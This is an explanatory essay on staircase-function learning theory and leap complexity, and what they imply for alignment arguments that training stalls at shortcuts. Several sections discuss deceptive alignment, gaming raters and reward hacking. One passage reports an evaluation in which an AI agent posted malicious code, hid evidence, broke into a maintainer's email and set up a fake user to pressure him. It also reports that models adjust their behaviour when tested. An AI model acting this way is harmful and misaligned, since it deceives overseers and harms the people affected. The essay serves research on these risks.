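# Staircase learning results and the claim that AI training stalls at shortcuts

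## The claim that training finds shortcuts first

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. Some researchers expect it to be hard because they think a neural network first learns behaviour that merely scores well, and that almost nothing then pushes it towards the behaviour its designers intended. The staircase results, a group of mathematical results about how networks learn, suggest a more hopeful view, in which the early, simple behaviour can be a step towards the harder one.

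### How training corrects a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and computes an output. Training starts with random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A program draws a small sample of training cases, measures how far the network's outputs are from the target outputs, and makes the small change to the weights that would shrink that error fastest. It then repeats these steps with another sample, a great many times in large training runs.

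The residual error is the gap between the target and the network's current output. It drives all further learning and is the only information about the designers' wishes that enters training. With the usual ways of measuring error, the correction from each training example is proportional to the residual error on that example, so the network learns a lot from a photograph it confidently misclassifies and almost nothing from one it already classifies correctly and with confidence.

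The targets come from an evaluator, which here means whatever scores behaviour in training: fixed labels, human raters, a reward model (a second network that predicts raters' scores), or an automatic test, such as a check that code runs. The intended behaviour is what the designers want the system to do, including in cases the evaluator cannot judge. A shortcut is a simpler behaviour that scores well with the evaluator on most or all training cases but differs from the intended behaviour elsewhere.

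Suppose a developer wants a network to tell cows from camels and collects 10,000 labelled photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 95 per cent of them, the animal is a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A network that takes the shortcut of using only the colour of the ground labels those photographs correctly, but it mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. The other 500 photographs are distinguishing cases, which are training cases where the shortcut and the intended behaviour give different outputs. The agreement rate is the share of training cases where they give the same output, here 95 per cent.

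Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, it gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 on grass and 0.05 on sand. Among the 5,000 grassy photographs, 4,750 cows each leave a residual error of +0.05 and 250 camels each leave −0.95. These errors total +237.5 and −237.5, so they cancel, and no change in how the network responds to grass would help. When the photographs are grouped by animal instead, the residual errors add up to +475 for cows and −475 for camels, which makes a combined push of 950 towards using the animal's shape. That push was 5,000 at the start of training, when the network gave every photograph a probability of 0.5.

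The shortcut has therefore cut the pressure to learn the real distinction to 19 per cent of what it was. For an agreement rate *a*, the fraction is 4*a*(1 − *a*), which is about 4 per cent when the ground matches the animal in 99 photographs out of 100, and zero when it always does. This calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the network already has a usable measure of shape, and a network without one must learn that too.

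### Two policies that give the same answers

One photograph in twenty exposes ground colour as a shortcut. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers), has described a case in which the shortcut might never be exposed. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he imagines a developer who trains one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 into the developer's account. The developer trains the AI to answer questions using only ones that people can answer reliably.

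The developer wants the AI to report everything it knows. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger announcement, it should mention the merger. If it inferred the merger from a month of talks between executives, it should mention the talks too. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and Christiano calls answering honestly, to the best of the AI's ability, the intended policy. But predicting how a human would answer also scores well on every question in the training set. More generally, a system could learn to produce whatever earns a good score. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy because it answers well only as a means to the score. The two policies give different answers to questions that no human could have answered unaided, where such a system would be most useful.

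Here the agreement rate is close to 100 per cent by design, because the developer chose questions that humans answer reliably. Any remaining distinguishing cases are ones where the human answer is wrong, so training penalises the honest reply. Christiano's reasons to expect the instrumental policy include these errors and the machinery for predicting people that the AI may already have.

Christiano did not conclude that training must produce the instrumental policy. He said that many optimists in machine learning expected to find a way to get smart enough models to generalise as intended, while many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. He disagreed with the doubters mostly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before declaring the problem hard.

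### The pessimistic argument

A thoroughgoing pessimist has an answer to the question of which policy training will find, and it runs as follows.

1. For most behaviour that designers want, some shortcut is simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Networks trained with SGD learn simpler things before more complex ones.
3. A network that has learned the shortcut has little residual error left, so little pushes it towards the intended behaviour.
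4. Training therefore ends with the shortcut in place, and the finished system follows it in cases the evaluator never covered.

Different writers supply different parts of this claim, and they don't all reach the same conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the claim about order most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He holds that "the first semi-outer-aligned solutions found" by a realistic search will not be inner-aligned, meaning that the search will first find systems that score well in training without having adopted the score's target as their goal.

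Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution, which he calls "the only case we know about". Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for reproductive fitness, yet it produced people who use contraception. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent passes far more information to the thing it shapes than natural selection does, and replies that evolution has produced a general intelligence, while experiments with gradient descent have not. That may be a fair reason to take evolution seriously, but the claim about order still rests on a single case, from a different kind of search, and on "deep theoretical reasons" that the item does not spell out.

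For the third step, Yudkowsky distinguishes false beliefs from wrong goals. A system with a false belief makes false predictions, which raise its error, and an update corrects the belief. But a system with the wrong goal may act well in every training case, leaving no error for an update to correct. In Yudkowsky's words, reality does not "hit back". His argument addresses the case where the agreement rate is 100 per cent, and the cow arithmetic supports it at that rate. The argument does not cover shortcuts that sometimes fail.

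Some alignment writers argue that training finds shortcuts first because SGD is greedy, meaning that each update takes the steepest improvement available at that moment. A network builds complex concepts out of simpler ones, so the concept that the designers care about tends to arrive late. By then, SGD has fitted rules of thumb to cruder correlates that the network could already represent. Together, these rules approximate the right concept well, so a replacement would have to start from nothing and compete with them for the small improvement that is left. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and the drop from 5,000 to 950 in the cow example is a mild instance.

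People who make this argument concede, more than the four steps suggest, that training can move past the first shortcut. On their account, a goal that is a good stand-in for the target in a weak system can become a bad one as the system gets stronger and pursues it harder. The score then drops, and training pulls the goal back towards the target. Correction and growth in capability alternate until the system understands its own training well enough to play along for its own purposes, which is known as deceptive alignment. Their pessimism comes from a guess that the period of correction is short.

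Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion but hardly relies on the third step. She describes a hypothetical company that trains a powerful model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. The raters make systematic mistakes, and a model that understands them can score higher by "playing the training game" than by being honest. Playing the training game means trying to look as good as possible and disregarding the raters' intent wherever doing so raises the score. Some error remains after the model has learned to be helpful, and it pushes the model away from what the designers wanted.

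The order of events is thus nearly the reverse of the order in the four steps. Cotra allows that a drive to help people could form early, since it would raise the model's reward while the model still understood little about its situation. Later training would then penalise the model for acting on that drive in a straightforward way. Honesty and gaming would earn equal reward if the company somehow removed every training situation that rewards deceit. Cotra thinks gaming would still be more likely in that case, but she doesn't defend that view in her piece.

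Evidence that networks keep learning after they find something simple would count against the third and fourth steps, but it would not reassure Cotra, who fears where the further learning leads.

### The worry in late 2026

Christiano restated the worry in November 2026, over three nights of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Yudkowsky has not softened his view either. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed by the forum user gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, he said that current human institutions cannot align superhuman systems.

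In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Christiano and his host, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard RLHF training as a stopgap because it rewards a high score and does not teach a model to help people. Hinton added that producing answers humans like is different from pursuing the goals we intended, which is nearly the same as Christiano's old distinction between the two policies.

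Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of its actions, broke into the maintainer's email, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. In another of the lectures, Christiano said that systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

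These observations are troubling, but they fit the four steps badly. Inventing a fake user to put social pressure on a software maintainer is far from the simplest thing a network could learn. It looks more like what Cotra described, a capable system that has gone well past simple behaviour and pursues success at its task by means nobody wanted. We also can't tell from one episode in an evaluation how training led to that behaviour. Patel (2026), introducing an interview in *Paul Christiano*, says Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

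### A reply from learning theory

The reply is that networks do learn simple things first but need not stop there. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) proved that a gradient-based method can learn certain functions, called staircase functions, by combining simple features it has already learned into more complex ones. If the behaviour designers intend has this structure, and the shortcut is one of its lower steps, then a network that learns the shortcut has made progress towards the rest, and the remaining error can drive further learning. In a small example from *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a paper on visual puzzles, a network trained to colour the loop running through the rightmost point of a drawing learned to colour that point first. No published argument that goes explicitly from staircase results to alignment has come to light, so this reply is a reconstruction,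 and its premises need to be stated and tested one at a time.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is one published work that comes close to this claim. It discusses alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a model's complexity trades off against its fit. In one of its maze experiments, stopping at an intermediate checkpoint would have left the designer with a misaligned agent that did not seek the cheese it was supposed to find. The paper contrasts its account with a standard view on which later policies refine and add to earlier ones. The staircase reply relies on something very similar to that standard view, so the paper is awkward to cite in support of the reply.

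A more similar argument, from 2023, holds that deceptive alignment is less than 1 per cent likely to emerge by default. It considers a model that has already been trained on a large part of the internet, and therefore has rough concepts of following directions and of ethics. Developers then train it to follow directions unless those directions violate ethical norms. If the model's goal is its own flawed understanding of that instruction, then whenever the flaw lowers its score, the easiest correction is to improve the concept it already has. Because the goal refers to that concept, the goal improves as well. Building a separate, accurate concept of what the developers want, and then faking obedience to it, would take many changes that bring no immediate gain. If the model's goal were instead to make paperclips, learning more about its developers' wishes would not change that goal.

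One critic asked how good the model's initial understanding of the intended goal has to be. If it has to be very good, a rough understanding is only another proxy, and the older arguments for deception apply to it. The reply in the 2023 argument is that the model need only aim at its best current estimate of the goal, which training will keep refining. That refinement requires training cases in which the proxy and the intended goal favor different behavior. The argument assumes that training includes such cases, since no proxy is likely to match the intended goal perfectly across a diverse training set. It also does not cover systems that aim directly at reward, so it does not address Christiano's instrumental policy.

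## How staircase functions are learned

The staircase results concern functions of bits, which are simple enough that a reader can follow the network's corrections by hand. An input is a string of d bits, written as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and every string is equally likely. The network is trained on strings paired with the target function's values, and must learn which few bits matter and how they combine.

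### Functions as sums of monomials

A monomial is a product of some of the bits, such as x1x2x3, and its degree is the number of bits in it. It equals +1 when an even number of its bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Every function on such strings can be written as a weighted sum of monomials in exactly one way, called its Fourier–Walsh expansion. The weight on a monomial, called its coefficient, is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the function and the monomial, so it measures how well that monomial alone predicts the function.

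Take the majority vote of three bits, which is +1 when at least two of the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. The vote matches x1 on six of the eight possible inputs and differs from it on two, so the coefficient of x1 is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. The same goes for x2 and x3. The product x1x2x3 matches the vote on only two inputs, which gives it a coefficient of −½, and all the other coefficients are zero:

majority(x1, x2, x3) = ½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3

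On the input (+1, +1, −1), for example, the formula gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1.

The target functions x1x2x3, a single monomial, and x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, a staircase, depend on the same three bits, hidden among many irrelevant ones. In the staircase, each monomial after the first multiplies the previous one by a new bit.

A learner gets no clue about the single monomial until it has all three bits. Among inputs with x1 = +1, the output is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and fixing x2 as well doesn't change that. With the staircase, x1 is useful on its own, because the average output is +1 when x1 = +1 and −1 when x1 = −1. On its own, x2 doesn't predict the average output. But among inputs with x1 = +1, the average is 2 when x2 = +1 and 0 when x2 = −1, so a learner that already uses x1 can detect that x2 matters. Once it uses both, it can detect x3 in the same way.

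### How the first step creates the signal for the second

A two-layer network adds the outputs of many neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input bits, h = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd, passes h through a fixed curve σ called the activation function, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The input weights start random, with size about 1/√d.

Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the residual error is roughly the target y. SGD then changes the weight wi, on average, in proportion to the average of y · xi · σ′(h), which we call the pull on wi. Here σ′(h) is the slope of the activation function at h.

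The pull can be worked out from the average of xj · σ′(h) over a bit xj, which is roughly wj times a constant. The bit shifts h up by wj on half the inputs and down by wj on the other half, so the average is half the difference between two nearby values of σ′. If σ′(h) is multiplied by several bits, the average contains one such weight for each bit.

When the target is a single monomial of degree k, x1x2⋯xk, the pull on w1 depends on the target multiplied by x1. Since x1² = 1, this product is x2⋯xk, which has k − 1 bits, and the pull is a constant times w2w3⋯wk. Each of those weights is about 1/√d, so the pull is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). Multiplying by a bit outside the monomial adds a factor instead of removing one, so the pull on that bit's weight is of order d^(−(k+1)/2). Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) give the same two sizes in *SGD learning on neural networks*. With d = 10,000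 input bits, the pull towards a degree-1 monomial is of order 1, while the pull towards a degree-3 monomial is about 1/10,000. Sampling noise in SGD hides a pull this weak until the network has seen a great many examples.

The calculation for the staircase y = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 is as follows, where c1, c2 and c3 are constants that depend on the activation function.

1. **The weight on x1.** Multiplying the target by x1 gives 1 + x2 + x2x3. The pull on w1 is therefore about c1 + c2w2 + c3w2w3. The first term contains no small weight, so w1 starts growing immediately.
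2. **The weight on x2.** Multiplying by x2 gives x1x2 + x1 + x1x3, and the largest part of the pull is c2w1. It comes from the x1x2 term of the target. At the start w1 is tiny and so is this pull, but it grows in proportion to w1.
3. **The weight on x3.** Multiplying by x3 gives x1x3 + x1x2x3 + x1x2, and the part that matters is c3w1w2, which comes from the x1x2x3 term. It stays negligible until both w1 and w2 have grown.
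4. **The weight on an irrelevant bit xj.** Every term of the pull contains wj itself as well as w1, so a weight that starts near zero stays near zero.

The proof in *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) uses an idealised case where all the input weights start at exactly zero. If every constant is 1, the weights early in training grow as w1 = t, w2 = t²/2 and w3 = t⁴/8, where t is training time. At t = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.008. The weight for a fourth step would grow like t⁸. For the single monomial x1x2x3, the pulls are c3w2w3, c3w1w3 and c3w1w2, so weights that start at exactly zero never move.

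This calculation treats the network's output as zero throughout. In ordinary training the output grows, and the residual error on x1 disappears as the network learns x1. The gradient on w2 remains because it comes from the x1x2 term, which is uncorrelated with x1 when all inputs are equally likely. The mean squared error of the three-step staircase falls from 3 to 2 when the network has learned x1, then to 1 and 0 as it learns the other two terms. Learning x1 strengthens the gradient towards using x2, whereas in the cow example learning the ground colour removed most of the gradient towards using the animal's shape.

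Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) model this mechanism with a handful of numbers in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. In their model, a1 represents how strongly the network responds to the first coordinate, and a2 how strongly it responds to the second. The model's coefficient on the first coordinate is proportional to a1, and its coefficient on the product of the two coordinates is proportional to a1a2. Because a1 appears in both, fitting the first term speeds up learning of the second. When they trained real two-layer networks on staircases of up to three terms, the loss fell in one step per term, at roughly the times the model predicted.

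The model does not follow rigorously from the equations of a real network, and Turnbull and colleagues call the agreement surprising. Its predictions are less accurate for targets that make individual neurons specialise heavily. The team drew its inputs from a bell curve instead of using the values +1 and −1, which suggests that the mechanism does not depend on binary inputs.

Besides finding the right coordinates, the network must also fit the target on them. In one run on bell-curve inputs in the 2023 paper, a two-layer network quickly found all three coordinates of a staircase but had trouble fitting the staircase's terms, and a five-layer network did better. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the stepwise fall in training error is also different from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later, and abruptly.

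### The first theorem and its experiment

In 2021, Abbe and colleagues defined a wider class of functions that a network can learn in this way. A function has the staircase property if every monomial of degree two or more in its expansion contains another monomial from the expansion with exactly one bit fewer. The non-zero coefficients must also lie between 1/M and M in size, for some number M, so that no step is too weak for the network to detect. The definition allows branches, as in x1 + x1x2 + x1x3, where x1x2 and x1x3 both build on x1.

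Their theorem shows that a certain network and training procedure will, with high probability, learn any function with this property to any desired accuracy, using time and samples that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of monomials, M, and the inverse of the allowed error. By contrast, earlier work had shown that noisy gradient descent on networks of polynomial size cannot efficiently learn single monomials whose degree keeps growing with the number of inputs, up to half that number. However, the theorem only shows what is possible in principle. One form of the explicit bound in its appendix has an exponent of 172,368, which makes it useless for estimating actual training times.

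The procedure is also far from normal practice. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, and the wiring between neurons is random and sparse. All weights start at zero, and the algorithm trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer, holding the rest of the network fixed. For each neuron, it adds a little random noise to the weights, runs SGD, and sets any small weights back to zero.

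These choices make the network easy to analyse. The wiring is so sparse that a neuron almost never has more than two active inputs (inputs that carry a signal). Squaring lets the neuron multiply them, because (u + v)²/2 − 1 equals uv when u and v are each +1 or −1. So each neuron learns the product of its two active inputs if that would reduce the residual error, and otherwise stays blank.

When the target is x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, a neuron connected to x2 and a constant stays blank, because x2 alone is uncorrelated with the target. A neuron connected to x1 and a constant learns x1, which leaves a residual error of x1x2 + x1x2x3. Later the algorithm reaches a neuron that receives the learned x1 and the raw bit x2. Their product correlates with the residual error, so the neuron learns x1x2. A further neuron then builds the remaining term, x1x2x3, from x1x2 and x3.

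The experiment in the same paper used a more ordinary network. Abbe and colleagues trained a residual network, a standard design in which each layer adds to what earlier layers computed, with five layers of width 40. They used SGD on inputs of 30 bits. When the target was the ten-step staircase x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2⋯x10, the error fell almost to zero, and the coefficients of the network's output rose in order of degree during training. When the target was the monomial x1x2⋯x10 alone, the same network with the same settings did no better than if it had ignored the input, and the coefficient of that monomial never rose.

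A learner searching for the single monomial has about 30 million ways to choose 10 bits out of 30, and only the full correct set has any correlation with the monomial. On the staircase, a learner that adds one bit at a time has 30 candidates for the first step, 29 for the second and so on, or 255 in total. By the formula above, the initial pull towards the degree-10 monomial is of order 30^(−4.5), or about two ten-millionths.

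A sum of ten monomials varies much more than one monomial and so produces larger errors to learn from, which could have made the comparison unfair. In the appendix, the researchers therefore scaled the staircase down to the same overall size as the monomial and trained on a fixed set of 60,000 examples. The network still learned the staircase and failed on the monomial. Using shorter staircases, they found the same contrast with bits that were +1 three-quarters of the time and with bell-curve inputs. These experiments give more reason than the theorem to think that the mechanism operates in networks people actually use, although they are all small and artificial.

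### Merged staircases

The 2021 theorem shows that training can learn staircase functions but doesn't identify the functions that training can't learn. Abbe and colleagues answered that question for one setting in 2022, using a looser condition than the staircase, called the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its monomials can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that no earlier monomial contained. A new monomial can therefore combine bits from several earlier ones. In the 2023 paper's terms, these functions have leap 1, where the leap is the largest number of new bits a network must find at once.

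| Target | New bits brought in by each monomial | 2021 staircase property | Merged-staircase property |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| x1 + x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | yes |
| x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | no | yes |
| x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 | 1, 1, 2 | no | no |
| x1 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4 | 1, 2, 1 | no | no |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | no | no |

The second target fails the 2021 definition because it contains x2x3 without containing x2 or x3 alone. It passes the merged version because x2 has already appeared in x1x2.

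The proof assumes a two-layer network so wide that its neurons can be treated as a continuous population. Training makes one pass over the data, so each update uses fresh examples. The number of relevant bits stays fixed while the total number of inputs, d, grows, and the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. This is a demanding limit, because methods that only combine a fixed set of features need on the order of d³ examples even for the three-step staircase.

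Abbe and colleagues describe the merged-staircase property as "necessary and nearly sufficient" for learning in this setting. It is necessary because without it the error stays above some fixed positive level whatever the learning rates. One function that lacks the property is x1 + x1x2x3. Multiplying it by x2 gives x1x2 + x1x3, so the pull on w2 is about c3w1w2 + c3w1w3. Every term contains w2 or w3, and the same is true of the pull on w3. Both weights start at about 1/√d, which shrinks to zero as d grows, so neither can start growing until the other has. The network learns x1 and then stops. With a finite number of inputs, the starting weights are not quite zero, and a network given many more examples can eventually get past this point.

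The property is nearly sufficient because training succeeds for almost every choice of coefficients. Once the monomials of a merged staircase are fixed, coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing a function that training cannot learn. Plain staircases, in which each monomial is the previous one multiplied by one more bit, have no exceptions if the activation function meets some mild conditions.

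The known exceptions come from symmetry. The function x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4 stays the same if x1 swaps places with x2, and x3 with x4. In the limit of many inputs, a neuron's weights on x1 and x2 start out equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and so do its weights on x3 and x4. The network must then give x1x3 and x2x3 the same coefficient, although the target contains x1x3 but not x2x3. Its lowest possible mean squared error is 1, which it reaches by giving x1x3, x2x3, x1x4 and x2x4 a coefficient of ½ each. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 4.

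A small change to the coefficients can break the tie. In a simulation, training stalled on x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2x3 but succeeded when the researchers changed the coefficients of x2 and x3 to 0.99 and 1.01. Still, exceptions with probability zero are not necessarily rare in practice, because real targets are not drawn at random. For instance, the three-bit majority vote is symmetric, and Abbe and colleagues note that symmetric functions arise naturally in applications. Some symmetric functions, such as x1 + x2, do not make training stall.

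The proof only covers networks whose first layer is trained before the second. Its main version uses the activation function (1 + x)^L, where L = 2^(8P) and P is the number of relevant bits, so L is nearly 17 million for three bits. An extension covers more natural smooth functions, with a technical caveat. The proof's bound on the number of examples is proportional to d, but the multiplying factor grows like e^(e^P), which has more than 9,000 digits for ten relevant bits. The researchers conjecture that long staircases need deeper networks. The 2021 theorem, despite its unusual training method, covers staircases with as many steps as there are inputs.

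### The steps are part of the target

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, extend the idea to much steeper staircases. In their hierarchical staircase functions, a new monomial can be the product of several earlier ones, so the degree can double at each level. With eight bits, one such function is a weighted sum of x1x2, x3x4, x5x6, x7x8, x1x2x3x4, x5x6x7x8 and the product of all eight bits. They proved that a deep network can learn these functions efficiently, again with a special layer-by-layer algorithm. They also proved that, under certain limits on the weights and activation functions, networks with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate the steepest of these functions when there are many inputs.

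Even this broad definition admits a product as a step only if it is a single bit or appears in the target's own expansion. All the staircase theorems have the same requirement. The lower steps are terms of the function that the evaluator scores, and learning each one reduces the error before the network has found anything higher. In the 30-bit experiment, both targets contained x1x2⋯x10. Removing the nine lower terms from the target made the same network fail, so the network did not develop useful intermediate steps when the target lacked them.

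The network also doesn't have to unlearn the lower steps to learn the higher ones. Once it has learned only x1 from the three-step staircase, its coefficient for x1 is already correct and will be the same when training is complete. If it stopped at x1, two-thirds of the original squared error would remain, and the evaluator would measure that error on the ordinary training examples.

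## Leap complexity and the cost of a missing step

A network trained on x1 + x1x2x3 learns x1 and then stalls, although it can eventually get past that point with many more examples. The length of the stall therefore matters more to the pessimistic argument than whether it occurs. A short stall is only a nuisance, but one that outlasts any affordable training run is effectively permanent. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues proposed a formula for the length of the stall, based on a quantity they call the leap.

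### Counting the new bits

To find the leap of a target function, list the monomials that have non-zero coefficients and put them in some order. For each monomial, count the bits that no earlier monomial contained, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that this largest count can take under any ordering. If the monomials use the sets of bits S1, …, Sm, in that order, then

Leap = min over orderings of max over i of |Si \ (S1 ∪ … ∪ Si−1)|

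where the expression between the bars is the number of bits in Si that are in none of the earlier sets.

| Target | Best ordering | New bits | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x3x4 + x1x2x3 | x1, x2, x1x2x3, x3x4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 + x2x3x4 | as written | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 | as written | 3, 1 | 3 |
| x1 + x1x2x3 + x2x3x4x5x6x7 | as written | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The first target has leap 1 because the three-bit product can come before x3x4. The product then adds only x3, and x3x4 adds only x4. Ordering the monomials by degree would put x3x4 first, where it adds two new bits at once and makes the leap look like 2. Training follows the better order without being given it, because the gradient on the weight for x3 grows as soon as the weights for x1 and x2 have grown.

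Leap complexity does not depend on the size of the nonzero coefficients. Adding 0.001x1 to x1x2x3 lowers the leap from 3 to 2, although the new term gives a very faint signal. The theory treats such a coefficient as a constant whose size stops mattering once d, the number of input bits, is large enough, but the required d may be much larger than in a real problem.

For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace powers of an input. The third, z³ − 3z, has leap 3 even though it involves only one input, because the gradient it produces for a small weight w is only of order w².

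### How long the wait is

The conjecture is that a fully connected network needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps of SGD to reach a given accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors. It assumes squared error, a fresh example at every step, and random initial weights with no preferred direction. It excludes a set of coefficients that has probability zero, which includes the symmetric cases that already cause problems at leap 1.

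With d = 100 input bits, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 100 steps for a leap of 1 or 2, 10,000 for a leap of 3, and a million for a leap of 4. With 1,000 input bits, a leap of 4 takes a billion steps.

Abbe and colleagues explain the exponent by comparing the average gradient with the noise in SGD. Suppose the target is x1x2x3x4 and d = 100, so each relevant weight starts at about 0.1. The average gradient on each weight is the product of the other three, or 0.001, while each example adds random noise of size about 1. With step size η, the noise from T steps adds up to about η√T, which must stay below 0.1 to avoid overwhelming the starting weights. A million steps therefore allow η = 0.0001. At that rate, a weight that grows by ηw³ per step reaches 1 after about 500,000 steps, so a million is enough. If training were limited to 10,000 steps, the noise limit would allow η = 0.001,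 but the weight would then need about 50,000 steps. The same calculation for a monomial of degree D gives about d^(D−1) steps.

This calculation also explains why the loss curve has a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. The weight takes three-quarters of the 500,000 steps to grow from 0.1 to 0.2. At that point the product of the four weights, which determines how well the neuron predicts the target, is still only 0.0016, so the loss has barely changed. But the pull is now eight times as strong, so the weight covers the rest of the distance in the remaining quarter of the steps.

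A target with several monomials produces one plateau after another. In their main demonstration, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 300 neurons on 100 input bits, with this target:

x1 + x1x2⋯x5 + x1x2⋯x9 + x1x2⋯x14

The monomials have degrees 1, 5, 9 and 14, and bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The network learned the first monomial, x1, in roughly d steps, the next two in roughly d³ steps each, and the last in roughly d⁴. With d around 100, that is about 100 steps for the first, a million for each of the next two, and 100 million for the last. By the same formula, the 14-bit monomial on its own would take about 10²⁶ steps.

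Other runs used five-layer residual networks. On x1 + x1x2x3 + x1x2⋯x6, which has leap 3, the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of input bits rose from 50 to 400. A network with 500 normally distributed inputs got stuck on z³ − 3z, but adding z to the target removed the plateau.

A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training has finished. For single monomials on normally distributed inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved that the first-layer weights stay very close to their starting values until shortly before the loss drops. If training stops while the weights are still that close, a small network cannot fit the target even with the best possible output weights. A developer who sees the loss level off after a network has learned a shortcut can't tell from the curve whether the next step is close, far off or missing.

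### The value of one intermediate step

The formula shows how much harder a target is to learn when a step is missing. A monomial of degree 2k has leap 2k when it is the whole target. Adding the product of its first k bits to the target replaces this single leap with two leaps of k, as the second row shows for k ≥ 2.

| Target | Leap | SGD steps | With k = 3 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2⋯x2k | 2k | d^(2k−1) | 10 billion |
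| x1x2⋯xk + x1x2⋯x2k | k | d^(k−1) | 10,000 |
| x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2⋯x2k | 1 | d | 100 |

Methods that only combine a fixed set of features gain nothing from the extra terms. They need on the order of d^(2k) examples in all three cases, which is about a trillion with these numbers.

Training time depends heavily on where the extra step falls. If the added monomial is x1x2 instead of x1x2x3, the network still has to find four bits at once, which takes about a million steps. If it is x1 alone, the network has to find five, which takes 100 million. The widest gap accounts for nearly all the training time, so an easy early step helps little if a wide gap follows it. This qualifies the reply to the pessimists, because a shortcut can be a real part of the intended behaviour and still leave the network too far from the rest.

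### What is proved

The theorem covers much less than the conjecture. It requires Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, and a target in which each monomial contains all of the previous one and adds a leap of at least 2. The algorithm trains the first layer before the second, and after each step it rescales or clips the first-layer weights to keep them within bounds. Under these conditions, Abbe and colleagues proved that about d^(leap−1) steps are enough to find all the relevant inputs. Their proof that the network then fits the target requires further restrictions on the target and the activation function.

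The theorem doesn't cover the demonstration with degrees 1, 5, 9 and 14, because that demonstration used binary inputs, began with a leap of 1 and trained both layers together. The theorem also gives the right total time but overestimates the length of the shorter plateaus. Correcting those estimates requires changing the step size during training and assuming that each leap is larger than the last. Ordinary networks seem to need only a constant step size, and the researchers don't know why.

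For Gaussian inputs, the leap also depends on the choice of axes. The function z1 + z2 + z1z2 has leap 1 along the axes z1 and z2. But z1z2 equals a quarter of (z1 + z2)² − (z1 − z2)², so along the axes z1 + z2 and z1 − z2, the second variable appears only as a square, which counts as a leap of 2. If a network's initial weights favour no direction, the relevant leap is the largest over all choices of axes, which is 2 here.

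The conjecture also says that fewer steps are not enough, and the main evidence is a lower bound for correlational algorithms. Such an algorithm learns about the labels y only through queries, in which it chooses a function φ of the input and receives the average of y · φ(x) with a small error. Gradient descent on squared error is close to this, because the labels enter the average gradient only through such products. Abbe and colleagues proved that correlational algorithms need on the order of d^leap queries for binary inputs. There are roughly d^k/k! different monomials with k bits, all uncorrelated, so a single query can detect only a few of them.

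For leaps of 2 or more, this matches the conjectured computing time of SGD, since each of the d^(leap−1) steps updates d weights per neuron. For bell-curve inputs, the proven bound is only d^(leap/2). Real SGD also differs from a correlational algorithm because it uses individual examples and its noise comes from sampling, while the bound allows worst-case errors. The match makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't prove this half of it.

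### Reusing data and changing the loss

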